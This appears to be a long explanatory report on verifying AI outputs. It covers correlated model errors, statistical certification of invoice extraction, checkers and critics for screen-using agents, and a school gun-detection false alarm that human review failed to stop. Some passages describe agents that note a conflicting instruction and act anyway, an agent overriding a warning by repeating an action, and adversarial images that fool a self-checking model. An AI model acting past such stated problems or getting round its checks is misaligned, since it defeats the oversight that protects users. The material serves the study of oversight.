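Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, measured this kind of correlation for VLMs that had to find a described object among similar ones in a photograph, and found 0.47 between models from different families and 0.63 between models from the same family. If the same figures applied to the two checks, both would miss 5.2% of errors if they used models from different families and 6.7% if they used models from the same family. A second check from another developer would then catch about half of the errors the first one misses, far less than if their errors were independent.

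The same study shows that agreement between models is better evidence of a correct answer than one model's consistency. The researchers ran Qwen3.5-27B eight times on each photograph. When at least seven runs agreed on an object, Qwen was right 85% of the time if at least one of the two other models chose the same object, but only 33% of the time if neither did, although there were just 39 cases where neither did.

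*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference in a text task, where small models had to estimate quantities. The errors of repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. With a correlation of *ρ*, averaging *n* answers is worth about as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

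independent ones. Five answers from one model are therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers, and even 30 answers from different models are worth only 1.65.

A second model can also be used to check the first one's answer without generating its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) gave one model's answer to another and measured how improbable it was under the second model. On multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The method takes only one pass through the second model, but it requires access to that model's token probabilities.

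Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. If a system compares two models' answers as a check, replacing both with more accurate models may therefore make the check less independent.

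Taking a vote among several models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was often outvoted by models that chose the same wrong answer.

These were text questions with a few fixed options. On an invoice, two models that misread a blurred account number will probably produce different wrong digits, so comparing their answers will catch the error. Comparison will work less well when the page has one plausible wrong answer, such as a print date near the top or a subtotal in bold, or when both models receive the same OCR text, including any mistakes in it.

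When models disagree about a record, it can go to a stronger model instead of straight to a person. In *Consensus Entropy*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) have several VLMs transcribe a page and accept the result if the transcriptions are similar enough. Otherwise, a stronger model processes the page again. This saves reviewers' time, but the stronger model may make the same mistakes as the weaker ones.

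### Certifying an error rate

Suppose a firm tests a threshold on 100 labelled records and finds no errors among those it accepts. The true error rate could still be 1% or 2%, because a sample of 100 can easily miss errors that rare. Learn-Then-Test, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, chooses a threshold in a way that accounts for such luck. It belongs to a family of statistical methods related to conformal prediction, which work with any model and need no assumption about how its scores behave. The firm picks an error limit *α* and a failure probability *δ*, and the method aims for

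P(true error rate ≤ *α*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

One version for document records works like this:

1. List the possible thresholds from strictest to loosest.
2. Take a calibration set of records whose correct values are known, and count the errors among those that the strictest threshold would accept.
3. Calculate the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were *α*.
4. If this probability is at most *δ*, the threshold passes. Move to the next one and repeat.
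5. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

The calculation is simplest when there are no errors. If the true error rate were *α*, the probability of seeing none in *n* accepted records would be (1 − *α*)ⁿ. For an error limit of 1% and 95% confidence, this has to be at most 0.05:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The firm therefore needs 299 accepted records without an error. One error raises the number to 473.

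| Limit on the error rate | Accepted records needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.4% | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Cutting the error limit to a tenth requires about ten times as many labelled records. This may be one reason published tests use limits of 5% or 10%, which would be far too loose for most payments.

Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids the need to correct for trying several. If the firm instead tested 20 thresholds and chose freely among those that passed, the standard correction would divide *δ* by 20. The firm would then need 597 records without an error to certify an error rate of at most 1%.

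The 95% refers to the chance of drawing a good calibration sample. If many firms each drew their own sample and followed the procedure, at most about 5% of them would end up with a threshold whose true error rate was above the limit. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the error rate exceeds the limit only when the calibration sample is unlucky. A firm can't tell from the sample itself whether it was unlucky.

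The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but then the system accepts almost nothing. This is why so few values were accepted in the tests by Jin and colleagues when stated confidence was the score. With a better score, the firm can accept a larger share of values within the same limit.

### When the guarantee doesn't hold

The method assumes that the calibration records and the new ones are independent draws from the same source. A new supplier, scanner or model version can break this assumption without obviously changing the scores. If the firm calibrates on invoices from long-standing suppliers and then takes over another company, the certificate doesn't cover that company's invoices. Jin and colleagues expect their system to send unfamiliar layouts to review, because the layout signals are weak for them. That makes errors less likely, but it isn't part of the guarantee.

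Fields from one document also aren't independent, because a bad scan or a confusing layout affects many of them at once. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, measured this effect on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from the OCR text of 800 receipts. At the tested threshold, it took 2.15 fields to provide as much information as one independent field, so a firm with similar documents would need about 640 fields to match 299 independent ones.

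A third problem arises if the firm uses the same data to train the score and to choose the threshold. The score then looks better on that data than it will on new documents. When Gurram did this with a flexible model and an error limit of 10%, the system accepted 42% of fields with an error rate of 12.7%. The error rate exceeded the limit in 38 of 40 repeated tests. Using separate documents for the two steps lowered the error rate to 9.2%, but the system then accepted only 27% of fields.

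The following results show how much the type of guarantee matters. They all use the same receipts and a 10% limit, and the certificates have 90% confidence.

| Guarantee | Fields accepted (%) | Error rate among them (%) | Tests over the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at most 10% on average over many calibration sets | 31.8 | 9.6 | 47.5 |
| Certificate, treating fields as independent | 17.1 | 6.8 | 3 |
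| Certificate, corrected for clustered fields | 14.0 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Certificate, treating only documents as independent | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The first guarantee sounds much like the others, but it allows a firm to exceed the limit almost half the time. The last one makes the most realistic assumption, and it accepted no fields in 47.5% of the tests. Part of the fall from 32% to 6% occurred because the certificates used a simpler score. With that score, the first guarantee accepted 21%.

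The true error rates are probably lower than these. Three people checked 149 fields that the system had accepted under a version of the first guarantee and found only two wrong, or 1.3%. The automatic labelling had marked many correct values as errors. Strict labels are safe, but they make the system reject fields it could have accepted. The strict matching that Jin and colleagues used may have had the same effect.

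Even a valid certificate limits only the average error rate. Suppose the model gets every invoice from one supplier wrong and all the others right. If that supplier accounts for 1% of the accepted invoices, the model meets a 1% limit, but the firm never pays the supplier correctly. The firm could certify each supplier or field separately, but each would need its own calibration records. Certifying 19 types of field at 1% would take at least 19 × 299 = 5,681 accepted values.

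### A guarantee based on the model's own judgement

Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, apply Learn-Then-Test to a score that requires no OCR, layout history or second model. They split a VLM's answer into single claims and then ask the same VLM whether each claim is true of the image. The score is

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

using the probabilities that the model gives to the two words. The system withholds every claim that scores below the threshold.

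On scanned receipts, this score had an AUROC of 0.73 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.68 for Phi-3.5-Vision, both old models. The probabilities of the claims' own tokens did much worse, at 0.49 and 0.54. Asking the model to check a claim therefore helps, but the score is still far below the 0.91 or more that Jin and colleagues got from combined signals. The comparison is rough because the tests use different models and documents, but a gap is expected when the checker has the same weaknesses as the model that wrote the answer.

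Because the score is weak, the system withheld every claim for 40% of the receipts with LLaVA and 53% with Phi, using 400 receipts for calibration and 100 for testing. The average error rates were 7.5% and 2.0%, but these count a fully withheld answer as having no errors. Among answers with at least one claim left, the rates are about 12.5% and 4.3%. These are the relevant rates for a payment system, which acts only on the remaining claims.

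The guaranteed limit is also looser than the 10% target. The researchers tested each threshold at 10%, but after correcting for up to 20,000 thresholds, they can guarantee a limit of only 17%. Choosing a short list of thresholds in advance would narrow the gap.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues warn that any change to the model requires recalibration, and that an attacker could design an image to push the model towards "Yes". The attack is a serious problem for invoices because the sender controls the image. A score that also depends on an outside OCR engine and past layouts would probably be harder to manipulate.

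### From fields to whole documents

A payment depends on several fields, so a low error rate per field can still mean many wrong payments. If an invoice has eight fields, each with an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that all are right is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

About a third of the invoices would contain at least one error. Keeping that share below 0.4% would require an error rate of no more than about 0.05% per field, and certifying that rate would take 5,980 accepted fields without an error.

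In practice, errors tend to cluster on the same invoices, which leaves more invoices free of errors. If every error fell on the same 5% of invoices, the other 95% would be error-free, whereas if no invoice had more than one error, only 60% would be. A firm can't tell from the error rate per field where its invoices fall between these limits.

The share of fields a system accepts can be much higher than the share of invoices it accepts in full. If it accepts each field 49% of the time, as on the real invoices in the study by Jin and colleagues, and these decisions are independent, it will accept all eight fields on only 0.3% of invoices. This figure would be higher, probably much higher, if accepted fields cluster on the same invoices. Accepting some fields saves work when a person needs to check only the rest, but the invoice still needs review.

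Certifying the whole decision is simpler. The firm can count an invoice as wrong if any field that affects the payment is wrong, and calibrate on invoices instead of fields. To certify an error rate of at most 0.4% at 95% confidence, it then has to review 748 invoices that the system would have paid and find no errors. At €2 per invoice, the review costs about €1,500, and the firm has to repeat it whenever the model changes. The clustering of fields within an invoice no longer matters, but invoices from the same supplier can still share an error. The sample should therefore include many suppliers, and a person should review the first invoice from each new one.

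## Checking actions on a screen before and after they run

An invoice record is complete before the payment runs, so a firm can check all of it at once. A screen agent that pays the same invoice on a bank's website takes perhaps twenty actions, such as clicks and keystrokes, choosing each one based on a screenshot taken after the last. The designer has to decide which actions to check, and whether to check them before or after they run.

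### From an instruction to a click

At each step, the model receives the user's instruction, the history of earlier actions and the current screenshot. In the design that Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, it then writes a statement of intent, such as "Click the Pay button", and a structured call that contains an action and a pair of coordinates. The coordinates refer to a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, whatever the size of the screen, so ordinary software converts them into pixels:

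*x* in pixels = *x* on the grid × screen width / 1,000
*y* in pixels = *y* on the grid × screen height / 1,000

If coordinates run from 0 to 1,000 on each axis, a click at (820, 640) on a 1,920-by-1,080-pixel screen lands 1,574 pixels from the left and 691 from the top. The operating system delivers the click to whatever is at that point, even if the statement of intent names something else.

Suppose the Pay button is 60 pixels wide and 24 high, and the model aims for the centre. An error of 12 units on the vertical grid, or 1.2% of the screen's height, moves the click 13 pixels and misses the button. The button covers about 0.07% of the screen. *MEGA-GUI* (Kwak, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes targets this small as a known problem and presents a system that zooms in before it clicks. One model narrows the screenshot to the region that seems to contain the target, and zooms out again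 if its guess falls outside that region. A second rewrites vague instructions, and a third finds the target in an enlarged crop.

On 1,581 tasks in professional software with very high-resolution screens, this system put 73% of clicks on target, compared with 37% for the third model alone. The system is a research prototype and took about 21 seconds per task. Newer models probably hit small targets more often than these models from 2025, but any model that outputs coordinates can miss.

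### Missed clicks, wrong targets and missing targets

A click on a payment page can go wrong in three ways:

- Missed click: the agent means to click "Pay", but the coordinates fall beside the button.
- Wrong target: the agent clicks accurately on "Save as template", having taken it for the button that sends the payment.
- Missing target: the agent clicks where a "Download receipt" button usually is, but this page doesn't have one.

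Recent taxonomies draw similar distinctions under different names. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) call a missed click a "grounding error", but only when the model's written reasoning names the right target. They give an example of a different error, in which the agent misreads a spreadsheet and enters a formula under "Total Hours" instead of "Total Earned". Correcting the coordinates wouldn't help there, because the click is accurate. Lee, Khan and colleagues list 12 types of error for their system, HiViG, including near-misses, misread labels (clicking "Sign Up" instead of "Log In") and clicks on elements that don't exist.

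How often each error occurs depends heavily on the software. For GPT-5.4-mini, Choi and colleagues report a missed-click rate of 27.5% on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and 70% on 50 web tasks, where the targets were smaller and closer together. These figures are rough because a language model assigned the labels and one task could have several. Giving the agent full screenshots from earlier successful runs raised the desktop rate to 36.1%, but cropping them to the area around each action brought the rate below 27.5%.

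The type of error also affects whether the agent can recover. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of failed desktop runs by 12 agents, in which experts found the step that caused each failure. The researchers then recreated the situation around that mistake and had agents take over and try to finish the task. The table shows success rates for three of their 11 error types, averaged over five agents.

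| Original mistake | Cases | Tasks finished after the mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right target, imprecise click or drag | 105 | 35.2 |
| Wrong button or menu item | 64 | 43.1 |
| Wrong file, cell range, column or slide | 40 | 12.7 |

Agents may have recovered so rarely from mistakes like editing the wrong spreadsheet column because the result looks almost normal, whereas clicking the wrong button often opens something visibly unexpected. There were few cases, and some mistakes had more than one label.

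Catching a mistake late also makes recovery harder. Qwen3-VL-Plus finished 46% of tasks when it took over one step after the mistake, but only 34% when it took over five steps after. An early check can therefore help even when every action is reversible.

Each of the three errors needs a different check. A checker can find a missed click by comparing the element at the coordinates with the agent's stated intent, and a wrong target by comparing that element with the user's instruction. To find a missing target, it has to establish that the element isn't on the screen. Some applications publish a list of their buttons and text boxes for screen readers, which ordinary software can use to look up what is under a click. But Kwak and colleagues point out that many modern applications draw their own controls, which has pushed developers towards agents that work from the pixels.

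### Instructions that no click can fulfil

Sometimes the target is missing because the user asked for something impossible. The agent should then stop and explain the problem. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConflictGUI, a benchmark that tests whether agents do this. It has 2,364 feasible instructions and 2,296 infeasible ones, each paired with a phone screenshot. Of the infeasible instructions, 1,122 contradict themselves, such as a request to click the delete button to save a file. The other 1,174 don't fit the screen, such as a request to click the red button when every button is blue. Language models wrote the infeasible versions, and human annotators verified them.

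The researchers tested ten agents on 1,800 of the feasible instructions and 1,696 of the infeasible ones. Eight agents chose the right action on more than 70% of the feasible instructions. On the infeasible ones, the agents stopped and reported a failure less than 10% of the time on average. The table shows the two best-known models, with and without a prompt telling them to check feasibility before acting.

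| Model | Right action on feasible instructions (%) | Stopped when the instruction contradicted itself (%) | Stopped when it didn't fit the screen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5, with the prompt | 76.2 | 50.6 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7 | 31.5 | 11.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the prompt | 67.2 | 58.5 | 42.2 |

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both models, so these figures may not describe their current ones. With the prompt, GPT-5 went from almost never stopping to stopping about half the time, and did no worse on feasible instructions. It could evidently identify many of these problems but didn't check for them by default. The prompt hardly helped some smaller models that specialise in operating screens.

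The scoring is strict, since an agent passes only if it ends the task with a failure report. Scrolling down to look for a missing button might be sensible, but it doesn't pass. Strict scoring explains only part of the result, because without the prompt, GPT-5 responded to about three-quarters of the infeasible instructions with the same type of action that the original, feasible version required.

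Huang and colleagues found that some agents acted without questioning the instruction, while others mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and clicked anyway. A second program could catch some of those clicks by reading the reasoning and holding any click that follows a stated problem.

The researchers' own remedy changes the model's internal vectors. They compared these vectors on feasible and infeasible versions of the same instruction and found the direction in which the two differ. When a new instruction moves the vectors far enough in that direction, the method adds another vector that makes stopping more likely. Combined with the prompt, this raised Qwen3-VL-32B's rate of stopping to 84% on self-contradictory instructions and 71% on those that didn't fit the screen, and lowered success on feasible ones by one percentage point. The condition is important because when the researchers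 applied the extra vector to every instruction, a smaller Qwen model's success on feasible ones fell from 71% to 46%. Like other methods that work inside the model, this one can't be used with most commercial models.

ConflictGUI tests one step at a time, but a real agent may have to open several pages before discovering that an invoice is missing. In a small test of 50 such tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B handled 2% correctly by default, 12% with the prompt and 36% with the full method. An agent that checks feasibility only at the start would miss these problems, so the check has to run again as new pages appear.

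A stricter feasibility check also rejects more requests that are possible. Kwak and colleagues measured this on OSWorld-G, a benchmark of 564 desktop instructions, 54 of which are infeasible. The models they tested on their own rejected between 0% and 39% of the infeasible instructions. One version of a separate check, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to write out its reasoning before deciding, rejected 68.5% of the infeasible instructions and 3.3% of the feasible ones. Another version rejected 78.0% and 5.3%, or five more infeasible instructions and ten more feasible ones.

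That trade-off gets much worse when impossible requests are rare. Suppose an office sends its agent 1,000 requests, ten of which are impossible. The first version would catch about seven and wrongly reject 33 possible requests. The second would catch about eight and wrongly reject 52. Whether catching one more impossible request is worth about 20 more interruptions depends on what the agent would have done with it. It's probably worth it for a payment to a supplier who isn't on the list, but not for a search in the wrong folder.

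### The dilemma of timing

A click can still have the wrong effect when the instruction is feasible and the click is accurate. Lee, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, explain why such errors are hard to catch. A pre-action check has to predict what a click will do, which can be as hard as choosing the click. A post-action check can examine the result, but it comes too late to stop a payment or message from being sent.

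When a task builds up to one irreversible click, software can check the earlier steps after they run and still prevent harm. For example, typing an amount into a payment form is reversible until someone presses "Pay". Software can let the agent fill in the form, then read back the amount and account number and compare them with the approved invoice record before allowing the last click. This checks the typing after it happens and the payment before it happens. It works only if the form shows everything that matters. A one-click purchase button leaves no chance for this check, and a menu item called "Submit" may do more than its label suggests.

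In those cases, the application is the best source for what a button will do, because its code determines the effect. VeriSafe Agent, which Lee, Im and colleagues built for phone apps, gets its predictions from the apps themselves.

### How VeriSafe Agent checks a booking

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to reserve a table at restaurant R before 7 pm, and to do nothing if none is available. The check has five steps.

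1. A language model, GPT-4o, translates the instruction into logical rules. It can use only states that the app's developers have defined, such as the restaurant's name and the time of the reservation.
2. The agent proposes an action, such as a tap on "Reserve".
3. Code inside the app intercepts the tap before the button's normal code runs, and reports the state that the tap would produce.
4. Ordinary software compares this expected state with the rules.
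5. If the rules hold, the app carries out the tap. If they don't, the software blocks it and sends the agent a list of the unmet conditions.

The language model writes three rules for the restaurant:

name = R, date = today, time < 19:00, available = true → Reserve
Reserve, success = true → Done
name = R, date = today, time < 19:00, available ≠ true → Done

All the conditions before an arrow must hold. The first rule states when the agent may make the reservation. The second ends the task once the app confirms the booking, and the third ends it if no table is available.

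Suppose the agent has found a free table at the right restaurant but selected 19:30. When it taps "Reserve", the app reports a reservation for R today at 19:30. The time condition is false, so the software blocks the tap and sends the agent a message that the time must be earlier than 19:00. The agent can then choose 18:30 and try again without having to cancel a booking. If the app hasn't yet reported a value, any condition on that value is false, so the agent can't end the task by treating unknown availability as "no table".

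This method also covers many coordinate errors. If the agent aims for "Reserve" but hits another button, that button's code reports its own effect. If the tap lands on empty space, nothing happens.

A condition can be false even when the agent has made no mistake. An agent buying three apples may add them one at a time, so the number is wrong until it adds the third. VeriSafe Agent therefore only warns the agent at intermediate steps, and lets it continue if it repeats the action. At critical steps, such as the reservation itself, a false condition blocks the action even if the agent repeats it.

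Lee, Im and colleagues tested the system on 300 instructions across 18 apps. Half came with a sequence of actions that fulfilled the instruction. For the other half, the researchers changed a detail of the instruction so that the actions no longer matched it. The best version raised a false alarm on four of the matching cases (2.7%) and missed one of the mismatched ones (0.7%).

For comparison, GPT-4o reviewed the agent's actions directly. When it reviewed each action in advance, it raised false alarms on 60% of the 25 most complicated cases in which the actions matched the user's instruction. These cases averaged 19 steps. When it reviewed the resulting screens instead, it was about as accurate as VeriSafe Agent on simple tasks but clearly less accurate on complicated ones.

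The feedback also helped the agent complete more tasks. It completed 10 of the 25 complicated tasks on its own and 23 with the best version of VeriSafe Agent. Feedback from the GPT-4o reviewers didn't help it complete any of the 15 tasks it had failed. Part of VeriSafe Agent's advantage probably comes from helping the agent plan, because it gives the agent a list of conditions to meet from the start.

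### What the rules depend on

The software compares states exactly as the rules require, but a language model writes the rules. If GPT-4o leaves out the time limit, the software will approve a booking for 20:00 every time. Even in the published example, the date in the rules, "today", is an assumption, because the user never mentioned one. The user probably did mean today, but the software would approve the wrong booking for someone planning tomorrow's dinner.

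VeriSafe Agent checks for badly written rules in two ways. Software checks their syntax and data types, and another model translates them back into English so that a third can compare the result with the original instruction. These checks catch some mistakes, but all the models may misinterpret an ambiguous request in the same way.

The lowest error rates also depend on having a stored list of relevant app states from an earlier success with the same instruction. Without that list, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 94.3%, and errors rose from five in 300 to 17. For a task that a firm repeats, such as paying invoices, a programmer can avoid the translation problem by writing the rules once and testing them.

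The method also assumes that app developers will expose the state of their apps. The researchers estimate that this takes five to ten lines of code for each state, which is little work for a firm that controls its own software. But a firm can't add code to its bank's app. The researchers couldn't add code to the commercial apps in their test either, so they annotated the screens by hand to imitate what developers would have supplied. The results therefore don't show how well the method works when busy developers write the reports, forget to update them after a redesign, or define the states too coarsely to reveal an error.

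The agent also helps decide how strictly it is checked. VeriSafe Agent applies the absolute block only when the agent marks an action as critical. If the agent mistakes "Confirm purchase" for a harmless "Next" button, it may not mark the tap as critical, and the system will then give only a warning, which the agent can override by repeating the tap. The method doesn't require the agent to do the marking, and it would be safer for the app's developers to mark the irreversible buttons.

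Text comparison is another weak point. VeriSafe Agent accepts two pieces of text as equal if a language model's numerical representations of them are similar enough, so "Jan 01" matches "January 1st". This helps with dates, but it may also match two different branches of a restaurant because their names are similar. As with extracted records, account numbers need an exact match.

The test errors were artificial, made by pairing a sensible sequence of actions with a slightly different request. Real agents also get stuck, repeat steps and open the wrong menus, and these errors may be easier or harder to catch.

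### Critics that judge a proposed click

When an app doesn't expose its state, a pre-action check has to work from the screenshot. HiViG uses a critic, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to judge another model's proposed actions. Software draws a red X on the screenshot where the agent proposes to click. The critic identifies the element under the X, predicts what the click will do and compares that with the user's instruction. It then grades the action good or bad. If the grade is bad, the critic names the type of error and explains it, and the agent proposes another action.

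The X keeps the critic from relying too much on what the agent wrote. In one example, an agent wrote that it was clicking the "Sales" menu, but its coordinates fell on the neighbouring "Catalog" icon. An earlier critic, GUI-Critic-R1, approved the click, while HiViG's critic identified the mismatch. Hiding the agent's stated intent in 30% of the training examples also helped. On a set of web tasks, agents guided by a critic trained without the X succeeded 20.8% of the time, compared with 25.3% for the full system.

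Across web, phone and desktop tasks, HiViG raised Gemini 3 Flash's average success rate from 41.4% to 50.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 31.0% to 38.3%. GUI-Critic-R1 lowered Gemini's rate to 36.1%. Bad advice can evidently be worse than no advice, because the agent may replace a correct click with a wrong one.

Most of HiViG's gain seems to come from the critic's running summary of what the agent has achieved so far, rather than from its click checks. With Gemini on the web tasks, the summary alone raised success from 30.5% to 42.9%, while the click check alone raised it to 35.1%. Using both raised it to 45.5%.

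A separate test of the critic's judgements confirms that it catches few errors. On OS-Critic-Bench, a collection of proposed actions that people had labelled right or wrong, it wrongly rejected only 1.9% of good actions, and 89.7% of its rejections were correct, but its overall accuracy was only 59.3%. These three figures imply that it caught only about 18% of the bad actions. That may be acceptable for a tool meant to improve average performance without blocking many good actions, but it's far too low if the critic is the only check before a payment.

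The critic can also miss fine visual details. In one case, it approved a click on dark red in a drawing program when the user had asked for red. The full system raised the average time per step from 8.2 to 17.4 seconds. During that delay, buttons may move as the page finishes loading, so the control program should take a new screenshot just before the click and confirm that the target is still in place.

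A critic can also choose among several actions. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had an agent propose eight actions at each step and trained a critic, described in *GAIA*, to estimate the probability that each was correct. They trained it on errors that real agents had made because randomly placed clicks do not resemble real mistakes closely enough. The system carries out the action with the highest estimated probability among those the critic judges correct. After a second round of training on harder cases, the critic raised the share of correct steps on a set of Android tasks from 55.8% to 65.6% for the small agent UI-TARS 1.5, and from 62.4% to 66.0% for a stronger commercial version.

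Two details limit what this means for safety. First, the researchers counted a click as correct if it fell within 14% of the screen distance from the reference point. On a phone with a screen 15 cm tall, that can be about two centimetres, so a click meant for "Pay" could easily hit "Cancel". Second, if the critic judges all eight actions wrong, the system still carries out the first one, whereas a payment system should stop.

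### Checking what the action did

In a test by Bu and colleagues, a critic that checked actions after they ran agreed with human judges only slightly more often than one that checked them beforehand, even though it no longer had to predict anything. On 200 steps, the critic that judged actions in advance agreed with the judges 88.7% of the time, and the one that also saw the next screen agreed 90.6% of the time. The difference of about four steps could be chance. The critics also answered different questions. The one that judged in advance had to say whether the action was a reasonable plan, and the other had to say whether it had the expected result.

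A check made after an action can still be wrong if the screen is ambiguous. HiViG bases its summary of progress on such a check, in which the critic compares screenshots from before and after each step. In one phone task, an agent tried to delete an alarm but only closed its detailed view. The critic mistook the closed view for a deletion and recorded a success, although the alarm was still on the screen.

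Software can avoid some of these mistakes by inspecting the system's state directly. In an example from Bu and colleagues, an agent had to save a report on the computer's usage to the desktop. Its command saved the file to the user's home folder instead, apparently because the agent treated the desktop as the current folder. A screenshot of the terminal could easily make the task look complete, but a program that checked the desktop would find the file missing.

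Someone has to write a separate state check for each kind of task. Bu and colleagues considered this impractical for their 20,000 varied training tasks and had language models judge the runs instead. Their judge agreed with experts on 90% of 500 runs, but most of those runs seem to have failed, which makes agreement easier to reach. Its F1 score of 77 implies that it correctly recognised about 85 successes and made 50 mistakes. A firm that automates only a few routine tasks can write a state check for each one. For payments, software could fetch the bank's list of transactions and look for exactly one transfer with the right amount and account.

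The check has to look for exactly one transfer because a false report of failure can be as harmful as a missed error. If a payment went through but the check reports that it didn't, the agent may pay again. Lee, Im and colleagues saw a harmless version of this when an agent kept switching an upvote on and off because it had lost track of whether it had already voted. After an unclear result, the agent should query the transaction list again before repeating the payment.

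### How a checker's errors add up

A checker's errors compound over the steps of a task, just as errors in individual fields compound over an invoice. If a checker errs on 10% of steps and its errors are independent, it will check only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of 20-step runs without an error.

| Checker errors per step | Runs free of checker error, 5 steps (%) | 20 steps (%) | 50 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
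| 10% | 59 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 90 | 67 | 36 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 90 | 78 |

These shares would be higher if the errors clustered on confusing pages. They also combine false alarms and missed errors, which have different consequences. Suppose an agent gets 2% of its steps wrong, and the checker misses 10% of the wrong steps and rejects 10% of the right ones. Without the checker, about 33% of 20-step runs would contain an error. With it, only about 4% would contain an error that the checker missed, provided the agent corrects every error the checker catches. But the checker would also raise about two false alarms per run. Most of the 88% of runs with a checker error would therefore have unnecessary interruptions.

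Those interruptions are still a serious problem because each one takes time and may lead the agent to replace a correct action with a wrong one. Even HiViG, with a false rejection rate of only 1.9%, would interrupt about a third of 20-step runs in which every action was correct.

VeriSafe Agent reduces this problem by using a language model to write the rules once per task and ordinary software to check each step. A mistake in the rules can still spoil the whole run, but the chance of making one doesn't grow with every click. Checking fewer steps also reduces the problem. If the first 19 steps only fill in a form, software can compare the completed form with the approved record once, just before the agent presses "Pay". The firm can then use a slower and stricter check at that point, such as asking a person to confirm the payment.

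## Human review and how it fails

The usual argument for human review is that people notice what software misses, so automation is safe if a person must approve every action. Myriam Rogers, then school superintendent of Baltimore County, Maryland, made a similar argument in October 2025, after armed police detained students over a false gun alert from a camera system. The system looks for certain elements, Rogers said in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling for review*, "and then humans have to verify them."

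The argument assumes four things:

1. The reviewer sees the evidence, not just the machine's conclusion.
2. The reviewer has time to look at it.
3. The machine's answer doesn't sway the reviewer.
4. The reviewer can stop the action, and it can't go ahead by another route.

Human review also works only if the error reaches a reviewer, which depends on how the system selects cases for review. In Baltimore County, the police came even though the official reviewers made the right decision within two minutes.

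### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

The county's system, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, is a purpose-built image detector, not a language model. It searches frames from thousands of school cameras for people and for objects that look like guns. But its alerts go through the same stages as a multimodal model's output: a reading, a check and an action.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains how the check should work. Trained safety staff look at each alert. Their department calls the police if they validate it, and nothing more happens if they cancel it. Principals and some other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness".

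On 20 October 2025, four students were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. One of them, a 16-year-old, had a bag of Doritos. The times below come from the school district, except for the dispatch time, which comes from the students' lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police After Four Black Students*.

| Time | Event |
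|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a member of the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

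According to the lawsuit, officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four students to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. They found no gun. One of the three people who had cancelled the alert worked for the police, so when the department sent officers, someone there had known for 15 minutes that the alert was false.

Omnilert's staff had reviewed the image before the district did. In The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips for a weapon*, a company spokesperson says that the image "closely resembled a gun being held", so the monitoring team verified it and passed it on within seconds.

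### The inspector's findings and the lawsuit

According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal received the alert as a text message, followed its link to a video and enlarged the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and reported in November 2025 that, on a phone, zooming in on the student's hand could make a user overlook the message that staff had cancelled the alert. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the school grounds.

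Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The district said it had trained administrators before it activated the system, but it had no attendance logs to show this. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector also warned that the district loses control over alerts once the police are involved.

The inspector found no racial bias in the software. The student's grandfather disputes this and questions whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Omnilert blamed the alert on the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way the student held it, while the inspector attributed it to the position and angle of the student's hand.

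The inspector recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app so that everyone sees them in the same format, and train school executives and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had already retrained its administrators and police partners.

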